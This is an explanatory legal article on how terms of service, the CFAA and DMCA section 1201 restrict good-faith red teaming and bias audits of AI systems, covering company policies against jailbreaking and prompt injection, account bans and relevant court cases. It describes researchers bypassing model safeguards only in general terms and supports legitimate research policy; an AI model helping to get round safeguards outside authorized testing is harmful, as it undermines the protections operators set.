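# Legal barriers to good-faith testing of AI systems: terms of service and statutory liability

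## Good-faith testing and the rules that can restrict it

Good-faith testing of an AI system means probing it to find and help correct its flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. AI companies test their own products, and so do many outsiders, who can breach the terms of service, the contract users accept to use an online product. Outsiders can also violate statutes. In the United States, whose law governs many of the leading developers, the statutes that matter most forbid accessing computers without authorization, breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and producing certain kinds of content for any purpose.

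### Who tests from outside

Security researchers look for weaknesses that would let someone break into, disrupt or take over a system. University researchers do this too, and they also measure how often a model gives biased answers or produces material that its developer meant it to refuse. Artists and news organizations also test AI systems. The artist Reid Southen, working with the scientist Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The New York Times studied ChatGPT's outputs for its copyright suit against OpenAI, which answered that the newspaper's research amounted to hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes both episodes. Its authors have a stake in the matter, because Southen is one of them and the paper draws on their own experience of testing AI systems.

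Much of this work is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to learn how it does so. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group that an organization has authorized to attack it. AI researchers use the term more loosely, and the outside testers Longpre and colleagues discuss may not have the company's explicit consent. Most of the legal questions arise when that consent is missing.

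Testers often need the product that the public uses, because the company may filter what users type and what the model returns. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Testing the model alone can miss flaws that ordinary users meet, or turn up flaws that the filters would have caught. Outside researchers testing released systems have discovered weaknesses in how models handle languages with little written material online. They also found that customers could remove safety training through the companies' own customization services.

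Another reason for outside testing is its independence from developers. Developers advertise their models' safety based on internal tests that nobody outside can reproduce, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Some companies invite outsiders to test models before release or run access programs for researchers, but the companies choose who can take part.

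Companies have a reason to restrict testing. A researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and a company that sees only the request cannot easily tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues, who want companies to stop suspending researchers' accounts, accept that making this distinction is the hard part of their proposal.

### Hosted models and models on the tester's own machine

A company's control over testing depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the company's servers, which receive each user's request and send back the answer. The company can therefore require an account, reject a request before it reaches the model, withhold an answer, limit the number of requests, or close the account. Social media companies have less control over what researchers see, because anyone can read many of the posts on a public platform, while a chatbot's answer appears only to the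 person who asked for it.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model themselves. The developer has no account to close and may never learn that a test took place. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that outside testing clustered on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason, and on OpenAI's models, which performed well and had a large public following. A downloaded model also does not change from day to day, and the tester can inspect its internal calculations, which hosted products rarely allow.

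Legal rules still apply to a downloaded model. Under the license for Llama 2, for instance, anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation lost the right to use the model. But the developer of a downloaded model has to find out about a breach and then pursue the person responsible, while the operator of a hosted model can switch off the account.

### Contract and statute

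A company's terms of service usually incorporate a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model. Breaking the policy therefore breaches the contract. Two federal statutes also come up often.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal statute against unauthorized computer access. It covers people who access a computer without authorization and people who exceed the authorization they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and private parties can sue in some circumstances.

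The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) added Section 1201 to copyright law. This section bans circumventing a technological protection measure, a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work such as a computer program. It too allows civil suits, and criminal charges can follow willful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

| | Terms of service | CFAA and section 1201 |
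|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | The company | Congress |
| Whom does it bind? | People who accepted the terms | Everyone subject to US law, with or without an account |
| Who enforces it? | The company, through its own moderators or in court | Federal prosecutors, and private parties who sue |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of the account; damages for breach of contract | Damages and court orders; fines or prison in a criminal case |
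| Who can waive it? | The company | Congress; for section 1201, also the Librarian of Congress, for three years at a time; the company in part, by giving permission or promising not to sue |

By giving a tester permission, a company can remove some of the tester's statutory liability as well as its own contract claim, because liability under both the CFAA and section 1201 of the DMCA depends on permission. A person does not violate the CFAA by using a computer in a way its owner has authorized, and circumvention under section 1201 means getting past a lock without the copyright owner's authority. Longpre and colleagues drafted a model promise on this basis, which they call a legal safe harbor. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no claim under the DMCA, and waive the parts of its terms of service that forbid the work.

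A developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing binds only that developer. An artist whose work the model reproduces keeps any claim she has, prosecutors are not bound by the promise, and the developer's permission is no defense if producing the content is itself a crime.

An exemption from a statute does not remove contractual restrictions. In 2024 the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, joined a group of academics in asking the US Copyright Office for a new exemption from section 1201. They acknowledged in a letter summarizing their meeting with the Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), that the exemption would not change any company's terms of service. Even with complete protection under section 1201, a tester could still have lost the account that the work depended on.

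### The definition of good faith

US prosecutors, researchers and campaigners have all borrowed their definition of good-faith security research from an exemption to section 1201. The current version is in the final rule that the Librarian of Congress issued in the Federal Register (2024). It permits a person to circumvent a lock on a computer program "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research", and defines that phrase.

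The person must access the program solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. The person must use the resulting information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or machines, or of their users, and may not use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

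The definition is partly circular because it defines good-faith research as, among other things, good-faith testing. The text does not separately describe the required state of mind, so a court would have to infer it from the tester's conduct: why they opened the program, what precautions they took, and where the results went.

Three words largely determine the exemption's scope. "Solely" applies to access, so a second motive at that stage can defeat the claim. "Primarily" applies to the results, so a researcher may also build a career or a business on them. "Designed" applies to the precautions, so a careful test that goes wrong does not automatically fall outside the exemption.

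The exemption's most consequential condition for AI is that the tester must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has authorized the work. Someone running a downloaded model on a personal laptop meets this condition easily, but testing a hosted model means using another party's computers, which requires that party's permission. The exemption therefore helps least when the company objects. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, recognized this problem and in 2024 supported an exemption for AI research without the condition.

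Earlier versions of the exemption were stricter. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman once asked the Copyright Office to remove a limit on the kinds of device covered, the requirement of a "controlled" environment, the condition that the research break no other law, and both uses of "solely". Today's text has no list of device types and no longer includes the word "controlled", but both uses of "solely" remain.

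The condition about other laws has changed the most. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a page from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, reproduces the 2018 wording, under which the research could not violate "any applicable law", including the CFAA. A tester who broke the CFAA therefore also lost protection under section 1201. The current rule replaces this condition with a warning that qualifying research may still incur liability under other laws, and that the exemption is no defense to them. A tester can now be liable under the CFAA and still be exempt from section 1201.

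These exemptions expire every three years unless the Librarian renews them. Supporters of the security exemption filed for renewal by the August 24, 2026 deadline (U.S. Copyright Office, *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). If the Librarian agrees, the security exemption will run until October 2030.

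Federal prosecutors use a similar definition. It appears in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual in which the department tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research but gives defendants no enforceable right. The department took the definition from the Register's 2021 recommendation, and its version differs from the current exemption in a few ways. It covers access to "a computer" and not just to a program. The research may promote the security of "online services" as well as devices and machines, which suits a hosted chatbot much better. The definition doesn't require researchers to own the device or have the operator's permission, and a policy about unauthorized access could hardly do so. Unlike the exemption, it includes an example of bad faith, which is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner.

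Who applies the definition also matters. A court would decide whether a tester met the terms of the exemption, and a prosecutor decides under the department's policy. Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered limited promises to security researchers but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

### Where security research ends and trustworthiness research begins

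Both the exemption and the department's policy apply to security flaws, but an AI system can be secure and still do harm. For example, a model might rank job applicants lower when their names suggest a particular ethnicity, even though nobody has broken in, no data has leaked, and the software is running as its developer built it. Testing for bias, discrimination, infringement or other harmful outputs is called trustworthiness research, whether or not security is affected.

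In 2024, the Hacking Policy Council proposed a definition that follows the security exemption almost clause by clause. "Good-faith AI trustworthiness research" would mean accessing a program solely to test or investigate an AI system in good faith for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". The definition keeps the exemption's requirement of a safe environment, its clause on copyright infringement, its warning about other laws, and its condition that the tester own the device or have the operator's permission.

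The proposal also makes two smaller changes. It leaves out correction, so it would cover finding a bias but not clearly cover fixing one. It also requires that the results primarily promote the trustworthiness of "the AI system", with no mention of the people who use it. This could affect audits that aim to warn people away from a product, because on a strict reading such a warning does not promote the product's trustworthiness. The drafters probably intended no such limit. They described trustworthiness as a broad term that includes security, but their definition lists no security flaws, so a tester looking for one would be safer relying on the older exemption.

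Some testing falls between the two definitions. A researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards to see whether it will write abusive text has found a way around a protective control, which sounds like a vulnerability. Yet the researcher has not broken into anything, and the discovery is a harmful output. Privacy research is also borderline. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) described that year's version of the exemption as broad enough to include it. On that view, testing whether a model reveals personal details from its training data would count as security work. This was GitHub's own interpretation, and no court had adopted it.

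In 2024, the Justice Department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office that the existing exemption covers many kinds of research into the security and integrity of AI models, but "may not be sufficiently broad" for research outside security. It recommended that the Office consider clarifying or amending the exemptions to cover bias and other harmful outputs. That year, Senator Mark Warner also urged the Office to consider expanding the exemption to "both security and safety flaws or vulnerabilities", and he counted bias under safety. Both requests imply that the word "vulnerability" does not clearly cover biased answers. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers quoted both letters in support of their proposal.

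Longpre and colleagues define good-faith research more broadly than any of the official texts do. They extend the Justice Department's definition to research that elicits any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. This covers the borderline cases, but it also ties the scope of protected research to a document that the company writes and can change.

The Librarian rejected the 2024 proposal after the Register found that companies' control of their platforms, not section 1201, caused the researchers' difficulties. The exemption therefore still covers only security research. Protection outside copyright law was also uneven when Stanford HAI published its brief in February 2025. People who tested conventional software for security flaws could point to company promises, established disclosure practices and the Justice Department's policy, but people who tested AI systems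 for safety or trustworthiness had nothing comparable.

### The definitions applied to four cases

A tester who finds a flaw and demands payment for silence does not meet any version of the good-faith definition. The U.S. Department of Justice concedes that such work "might be called 'research,'" but denies that it is in good faith. The exemption and the 2024 proposal also exclude it, because their condition on results concerns what happens to the information afterwards, and a flaw kept secret for a fee improves nobody's security. Honest motives at the start would not change this. Payment alone does not rule out good faith. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws and often require them to keep quiet while the company makes repairs. These programs differ from extortion because the company offers the money and receives the report, rather than paying under threat.

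A competitor running a benchmark is a closer case. If the rival only wants to show that its own model answers more questions correctly, it is not investigating a flaw, and neither definition applies. If it instead measures how often each model produces racist text, the subject fits the trustworthiness definition, and being a commercial rival does not disqualify it. Other exemptions in the same rule do depend on who the user is. The one for computer analysis of large film collections, for example, covers only researchers at nonprofit universities and people working under them. The security exemption and the 2024 proposal have no such limit, so they can cover the many security researchers who work for profit. The rival may still fail the "solely" requirement, because a company that tests a competitor in order to write an advertisement has a second purpose. Its position improves if it reports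 the results to the competitor and publishes its methods, but a court could still find that marketing was its main purpose.

It is harder to say whether a researcher who publishes a working bypass before telling the company has acted in good faith, because none of the definitions mentions notice. The requirement of a safe environment applies to the testing, not the publication. The answer therefore depends on whether the researcher used the information primarily to promote security or safety, and people in the field disagree about that. Publication warns users and puts pressure on a company that has ignored earlier reports, but it also gives the method to anyone who wants to misuse it before the flaw is fixed. A court would probably consider how much detail the researcher released, how much harm the bypass made possible, and whether the researcher had any reason for not contacting the company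 first. If the bypass made it easy to extract copyrighted works from the model, publication could also breach the clause on infringement.

Company promises tend to be clearer on this point than the law. Under the model commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted, a researcher must report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who published first might therefore satisfy the exemption but lose the company's protection. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers had no shared expectations about whether or when to notify a company.

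The last case is a bias audit, in which a sociologist sends a hosted model several thousand invented résumés, identical except for the names, and compares the scores. The audit harms nobody and its purpose is plain, but the current exemption from section 1201 does not cover it because it does not look for a security flaw. She may not need an exemption, since sending ordinary requests through her own account does not bypass any access controls. Although NTIA supported the researchers, it concluded that section 1201 would not apply to most of the activities they described.

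If the company blocks her requests or closes her account and she looks for a way around the block, she might then need an exemption. The 2024 proposal would have covered her subject, but it would still have required permission from whoever operates the computers. An AI company ordinarily grants or refuses that permission in its terms of service.

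## What terms of service forbid, and what happens when a tester breaks them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users from bypassing their models' safeguards. A tester who does so may well lose an account but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A company can close an account without going to court, but to win damages for breach of contract it would have to show that the test caused it a loss.

### Bypassing safeguards

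OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither phrase. The first might refer only to testing other people's systems with OpenAI's tools, since the same list forbids breaking into those systems, but a cautious tester would assume that it also covers OpenAI's own models. OpenAI does not mention the testing ban in its summary of this version's changes, so the ban is probably older.

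OpenAI used to exempt some research. Under an earlier version of the policy, which the website WiredWhite reproduced, users could circumvent safeguards if OpenAI supported the work, as it did for the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network. They could also do so without anyone's approval for research that followed the company's publication policy. The current version has no such exception, but OpenAI may make "case-by-case exceptions" for specific partners after reviewing who they are, what they propose to do and what precautions they will take. Each approval covers only that partner and that use. OpenAI's only example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

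Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, also requires users to get the company's authorization before they bypass the guardrails of its Claude models by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs." The policy's two examples are jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model will read.

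The same policy has an exception for security research, but it does little for people who test Claude. It covers work on systems that the user owns or operates, work that the system's owner has authorized, and work within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program. The exception also applies only to the policy's section on compromising computer systems, not to the section that bans jailbreaking, so a researcher still needs Anthropic's permission to attack Claude.

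Most of the changes to Anthropic's usage policy clarify existing rules, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The policy now also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This could worry red teamers, who may send a model hundreds of hostile messages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reported that model testing and research fall outside the rule's stated scope. But the rule itself contains no research exception, so a tester would have to argue that the abuse was not "needless".

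Google's written policy is more open to research. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that helps people get around safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking its policies. But Google "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where large public benefits outweigh the harm. The policy describes no way to obtain an exception in advance. A suspended researcher can cite these exceptions on appeal, but Google still decides whether they apply.

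Elon Musk's company xAI took an approach closer to Anthropic's. Its acceptable use policy of early 2025 allowed people to circumvent safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had the company's approval.

### Automated queries, reverse engineering and competing models

Large tests need automation. The sociologist with several thousand invented résumés cannot paste them into a chat window one at a time. If she writes a script to do it on Claude's website, she breaches Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which ban access "through automated or non-human means". The ban does not apply to customers who use an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and Anthropic offers it under separate commercial terms.

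OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of products such as ChatGPT, forbid them to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". The agreement for businesses and developers is looser, banning data extraction "other than as permitted through the Services". The API is designed to receive requests, so an ordinary audit that uses it should not breach that clause.

The API does not help testers who need to examine the public product, including its filters, because the companies forbid automation on that product. Midjourney's users had even less choice in 2024, when its terms barred automated tools and the company offered no public API.

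Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit reverse engineering, except where the law overrides the prohibition. OpenAI's ban also covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including models and algorithms. Read broadly, this could cover a researcher who infers a model's size or hidden instructions from its answers. OpenAI's November 2026 policy adds a ban on extracting "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards. Researchers would need to be careful with that clause if they want to check whether a model's hidden reasoning matches the explanation it gives users.

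The ban on building competitors mainly targets rival developers, but it can affect testers too. Anthropic forbids anyone to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, whether or not the new model would compete with Claude. As written, this covers evaluators who collect thousands of answers and train a small model to grade them, as some do. OpenAI restricts training only for models meant as substitutes for its own, and it expressly permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within those limits, which still apply if someone later uses an evaluation's outputs to train a competitor. A laboratory is probably safe publishing its transcripts so that others can check its work, but not giving them to a rival developer for training.

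Meta has relaxed this kind of rule. Its 2023 license for Llama 2 barred users from improving other language models with Llama's outputs. A year later, the Llama 3.1 license allowed this as long as the resulting model's name included "Llama".

### Prohibited outputs and publication

A tester can also breach the terms by asking a plain question, with no attempt to trick the model. All three companies list content that users may not produce, such as material promoting hatred or violence. Google bans "generating or distributing" such content, so a tester can break the rule without showing the result to anyone. A study of how often a model writes hate speech would break it each time the model wrote some. Failed attempts can also count against the tester, because Google's help page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists attempts to generate prohibited content among the signs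 of misuse that the company looks for. Anthropic is more forgiving and tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Software companies have long used contract terms to try to control the publication of test results. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose benchmark in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without its consent. By contrast, OpenAI writes in its *Sharing & publication policy* that "we welcome research publications related to the OpenAI API", but adds that it may take action over publications about security or misuse.

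Anthropic's consumer terms contain no DeWitt clause, but a general provision could serve a similar purpose. It prohibits conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company or others to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A truthful report that Claude gives biased answers could harm Anthropic's reputation. Courts would probably not let the company collect damages for such a report, but the provision gives it grounds to close the author's account.

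### Warnings, suspensions and bans

The mildest consequence is a warning. Once Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. Repeated violations may lead to restrictions. These can extend beyond AI products to the user's whole Google account, which for many researchers holds their email and files.

Anthropic may warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access on suspicion of a violation, according to its policy, and it does not promise to warn them first. Under its consumer terms, it may act without notice if it believes someone has broken them, and a subscriber who loses access for a violation gets no refund. OpenAI may suspend an account if it determines the user broke the rules or that their use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone.

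Much of this enforcement begins with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyze what users type and do for signs of a violation. A test built to resemble an attack is likely to trigger the same signals as a real one.

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, up from 690,000 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans in the later period, compared with 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals in the earlier one. Reversals equaled about 3% of appeals in both periods.

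These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many of the banned users were testers. The low reversal rate also doesn't prove that the bans were correct, because the company that imposed them also decided the appeals, and most banned users never appealed.

Anthropic forbids banned users to open a new account or use someone else's, and it forbids other people to give them access, so a professor who lends her login to a banned student also breaks the rules. A tester who returns after a ban may also face a claim of unauthorized access under the CFAA. Courts considered a related issue in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*.

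The company can take any of these measures without going to court, because users have agreed that it can stop serving them. A user who thinks the company was wrong has to sue, and she can recover little. Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's limit is also the greater of $100 or what the user paid, but it counts payments for the service in question over the previous 12 months. Some jurisdictions do not enforce such caps in full.

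Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that legislators had done little to give outsiders a right to test. The European Union's AI Act required red teaming and risk assessments of some models but set no minimum conditions for either. British and American policy documents discussed outside access but did not require companies to provide it.

### Demand letters and lawsuits

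A company that wants to do more than cut off access can have its lawyers send a letter demanding that the tester stop, delete the data or withdraw a publication. A letter is inexpensive and doesn't commit the company to further action. The company can also use its terms to discredit evidence, as OpenAI did in the New York Times case when it argued in its defense that the newspaper's prompts had violated the terms of use.

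Developers rarely sue over breaches of their terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a late 2024 paper by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, found that users regularly broke AI companies' terms, but that no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or a court order. Henderson and Lemley suspected that the developers doubted the terms were enforceable.

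OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen California law to govern their terms. Under that law, a company suing for breach of contract must show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the user broke a term, and that the breach caused damage.

Proving a contract is usually easy, because people click to accept the terms when they create an account. Courts are more skeptical when a site posts its terms behind a link and treats visitors as having agreed. Changes to the terms can also be hard to enforce. Anthropic treats users who continue after it posts new terms as having accepted them, but in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) a federal appeals court refused to bind a customer to new terms that the company had posted online without telling him. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. A tester who signed up under the old exception for research might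 argue that she never agreed to lose it, though her argument is weaker if she received notice and kept using the service.

Breach is easy to prove when a tester has published her jailbreaks, since the paper records them. It is harder to prove when the clause is vague, because judges generally read an unclear standard-form contract against the company that wrote it. That rule would help someone accused of "unsolicited safety testing" for running a public benchmark.

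Damages are the hardest part of the company's claim to prove. The tester has usually paid for her requests, and a few thousand more make no measurable difference to a service with millions of users. Engineers may spend time fixing the flaw, but it was there before she found it. Customers may leave after reading her results, but they leave because of what she reported about the product, not because she broke the terms. The company can also recover only the kinds of loss that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. California's civil code lets a court award a nominal sum for a harmless breach, but that would hardly cover the cost of suing.

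The company would have a stronger claim if the test had caused it a measurable loss. This could happen if the tester overloaded the servers, avoided paying for requests, or published a method that criminals then used against the company's customers. Such conduct would often fall outside good-faith testing, at least where the tester had taken no precautions.

Anthropic drafted its consumer terms to avoid having to prove harm. Users agree that damages from a breach "would be difficult to determine", that the harm would be irreparable, and that a court order is the best remedy. They also waive any requirement that Anthropic prove actual damage. These terms could help Anthropic obtain an injunction ordering a tester to stop, although federal judges generally give such concessions some weight but still decide for themselves whether the harm is irreparable. The clause could also hurt Anthropic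 in a claim for money, since its contract describes the loss as hard to calculate.

A tester may owe more than the company's direct losses. Users of Anthropic's consumer products agree to indemnify the company, which means covering liabilities and legal fees that arise from their breach of the terms. If someone sued Anthropic over content that a tester had produced and published, the company could try to recover its costs from the tester. OpenAI requires indemnity only from businesses and organizations, which could include a university but not an individual researcher.

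Anthropic sends disputes to courts in San Francisco, while OpenAI sends most of them to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. OpenAI also keeps the right to ask a court for an order stopping "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". If OpenAI sought damages from a tester, the claim would probably end in a private decision that set no precedent for other researchers.

### Legal limits on banning publication

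In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, a security software company, from using a notice worded to forbid customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The company had sold its programs with the notice and cited it when demanding that *Network World* magazine retract an unfavorable review of its firewall. The state's attorney general then sued.

The decision was narrow. The judge found it deceptive for the notice to call the restrictions "rules and regulations", because customers might think they came from the government or some other outside authority. The court did not hold that every ban on publishing reviews is void, so a company that stated the restriction plainly as its own could argue that the decision doesn't apply to it.

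The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in a standard-form contract that prevent an individual customer from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of a product, or that penalize the customer for doing so. A bias audit of a chatbot is a performance assessment in the ordinary sense. If Anthropic relied on its "reputational harms" clause to sue a subscriber over an honest audit, she could argue that the act voids the clause as applied to her audit.

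The act protects what a researcher publishes, but not how she did the research. A company could accept her right to report that its model wrote racist jokes and still object that she had jailbroken the model to get them. The act applies to contracts for selling or leasing goods and services, so it is uncertain whether it covers free accounts. It protects individuals who had no real chance to negotiate, which may exclude a laboratory working under a negotiated agreement. Companies can still protect trade secrets. Only the Federal Trade Commission and the states can bring cases under the act, so a researcher can use it to defend herself but not to sue.

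It is also unclear whether the act would stop a company from closing an account in response to a review. Losing access looks like a penalty, but the company would rarely need to mention the review, because a tester will usually have broken some other rule.

### Limits from copyright law and free speech

Federal copyright law can preempt, or override, a contract that interferes with it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued a firm for collecting and selling public posts from its site, which X's terms prohibited. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit. X's users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a nonexclusive license. Alsup reasoned that X was trying to control who could copy material it did not own, and that enforcing its terms would in effect give it a private copyright system alongside the one Congress created.

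AI companies may be in a weaker position than X. OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in a model's answers to the user who requested them. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright doesn't protect most outputs, and probably doesn't protect the model weights either. A company that forbids people to copy or reuse those answers is therefore trying to control something it has given away or that nobody owns. The argument is strongest against bans on collecting outputs or using them to train competing models.

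The argument that copyright law overrides terms of service is much weaker against a ban on jailbreaking. Such a ban restricts how people behave on a company's servers, not copying, and Alsup's reasoning left room for claims that a scraper had harmed X's servers. Other courts may not follow him even on copying. Since *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), some federal appeals courts have enforced contracts that restrict copying, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it while copyright binds everyone. The federal appeals court in New York took a view closer to Alsup's in 2022, when it rejected the lyrics website Genius's contract claim against Google.

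*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024) more closely resembles the situation of a researcher who publishes unfavorable findings. The center, a nonprofit, had reported on hate speech on X after Elon Musk bought the company. X alleged that the center had broken the platform's terms by scraping posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising revenue it said it had lost because advertisers read the reports. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

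Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case under a California law against suits that punish speech. He concluded that X wanted compensation for the effect of the reports and could not avoid the protections for speech by calling its claim a breach of contract. He also found that X's losses were not a foreseeable result of scraping. X appealed.

The same reasoning would make it difficult for an AI company to recover damages for customers or investment it lost because of an accurate audit. The company could still sue for costs that the testing itself caused, such as repairing a server. The California law also makes a company that loses in this way pay the defendant's legal fees, which may discourage weak suits. But the defendant must first find a lawyer and win, and not every state has a comparable law.

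### Why companies want broad terms

AI companies face organized abuse of their products. Anthropic described state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. If a company could act only after proving bad intent, much of the damage would already be done. A broad rule lets it close an account based on what it can observe.

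Companies also have reason to doubt people who call themselves researchers, because attackers would do the same if it exempted them from the ban on jailbreaking. A company would have to check identities and affiliations, and even a real university address would not prove that the user intended to report what she found. OpenAI gives a separate safety reason for its limits on training, arguing that copying a model's abilities through training can transfer them "without carrying those safeguards over".

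Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse if courts refused to enforce their terms. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful than leave the choice to each company's lawyers. Their proposal would take time, and companies need some way to respond to abuse in the meantime.

Companies can already stop misuse quickly by suspending accounts. The cases on preemption and critical speech limit what a company can win in court, but they do not require it to keep serving anyone. The need to stop misuse quickly is therefore a good argument for the power to suspend accounts, but a weaker one for suing a researcher months later, and it hardly explains a clause about reputational harm.

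Companies can also distinguish some legitimate users from attackers when they choose to. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which people who need Claude's help with sensitive work can apply to use it with adjusted safeguards. The policy includes an email address and a feedback button for people who want to report that Claude itself is biased or harmful, but no promise that the testing behind a report will go unpunished.

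## When breaking the terms becomes unauthorized access

A tester who breaks an AI company's terms of service usually loses no more than her account. If her test also violates the CFAA, she could go to prison, and the company could sue her without relying on a contract. Since 2021, breaking the terms alone has rarely violated the statute. Testers face more risk when they keep using a service after the company has told them to stop, or when they access another person's data.

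### The two access offenses

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The first phrase applies to people who have no right to use the computer, and the second to people who may use it but obtain information in it that they are not entitled to. Courts have read the statute to cover any computer connected to the internet, including those that host AI models.

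The statute has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. A good motive does not help much either. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) that courts ask whether a person meant to access the computer, not why. Someone who gets past a login page to find and report a flaw can therefore be as liable as someone who does it to steal.

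A first offense of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain, meant to further another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a range of one to 20 years for the statute's offenses as a group.

A separate offense applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. A person with a valid account can commit this offense because it does not require unauthorized access.

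Companies can also sue over unauthorized access, but to win they must normally prove at least $5,000 in losses within one year, according to the law firm Cooley's client alert *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Losses include the cost of responding to the violation, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost while service is interrupted. At $200 an hour, 25 hours of engineers' time would reach the threshold.

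### How a broken contract could become a crime

The argument for treating a breach of the terms as a crime is that the terms define what users have permission to do. Because testing breaks the terms, the argument goes, the tester is using the computer without permission, which is a crime under the CFAA.

Testing an AI system often breaks its terms of service, though an ordinary bias audit through an API may break no rule. The claim that breaking the terms makes access unauthorized is weaker, because it equates permission to use a computer with permission to use it for a particular purpose. A gym member who takes photographs where the gym forbids them has broken a rule, but she did not enter the gym illegally.

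Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether breaking terms of use counted as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four that treated access for an improper purpose as a violation, which usually meant access that broke an agreement or policy. Three others, including the courts for New York and California, required more, such as getting around a technical barrier. The broad reading helped website owners sue people who had broken their terms, a use of the law that Henderson and Lemley describe as the CFAA's "second career" as a "super-charged civil tort claim."

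Researchers won an early ruling against the broad reading in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The researchers planned to test hiring websites for race and sex discrimination by creating accounts for invented people. The sites' terms prohibited such accounts, and the researchers sued the government because they feared prosecution. Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that their plans would not violate the CFAA and dismissed the case as moot. He reasoned that websites' terms give poor warning of what is criminal, because they are long, rarely read, and can change at any time. He also reasoned that making it a crime to break them would let every website owner define crimes.

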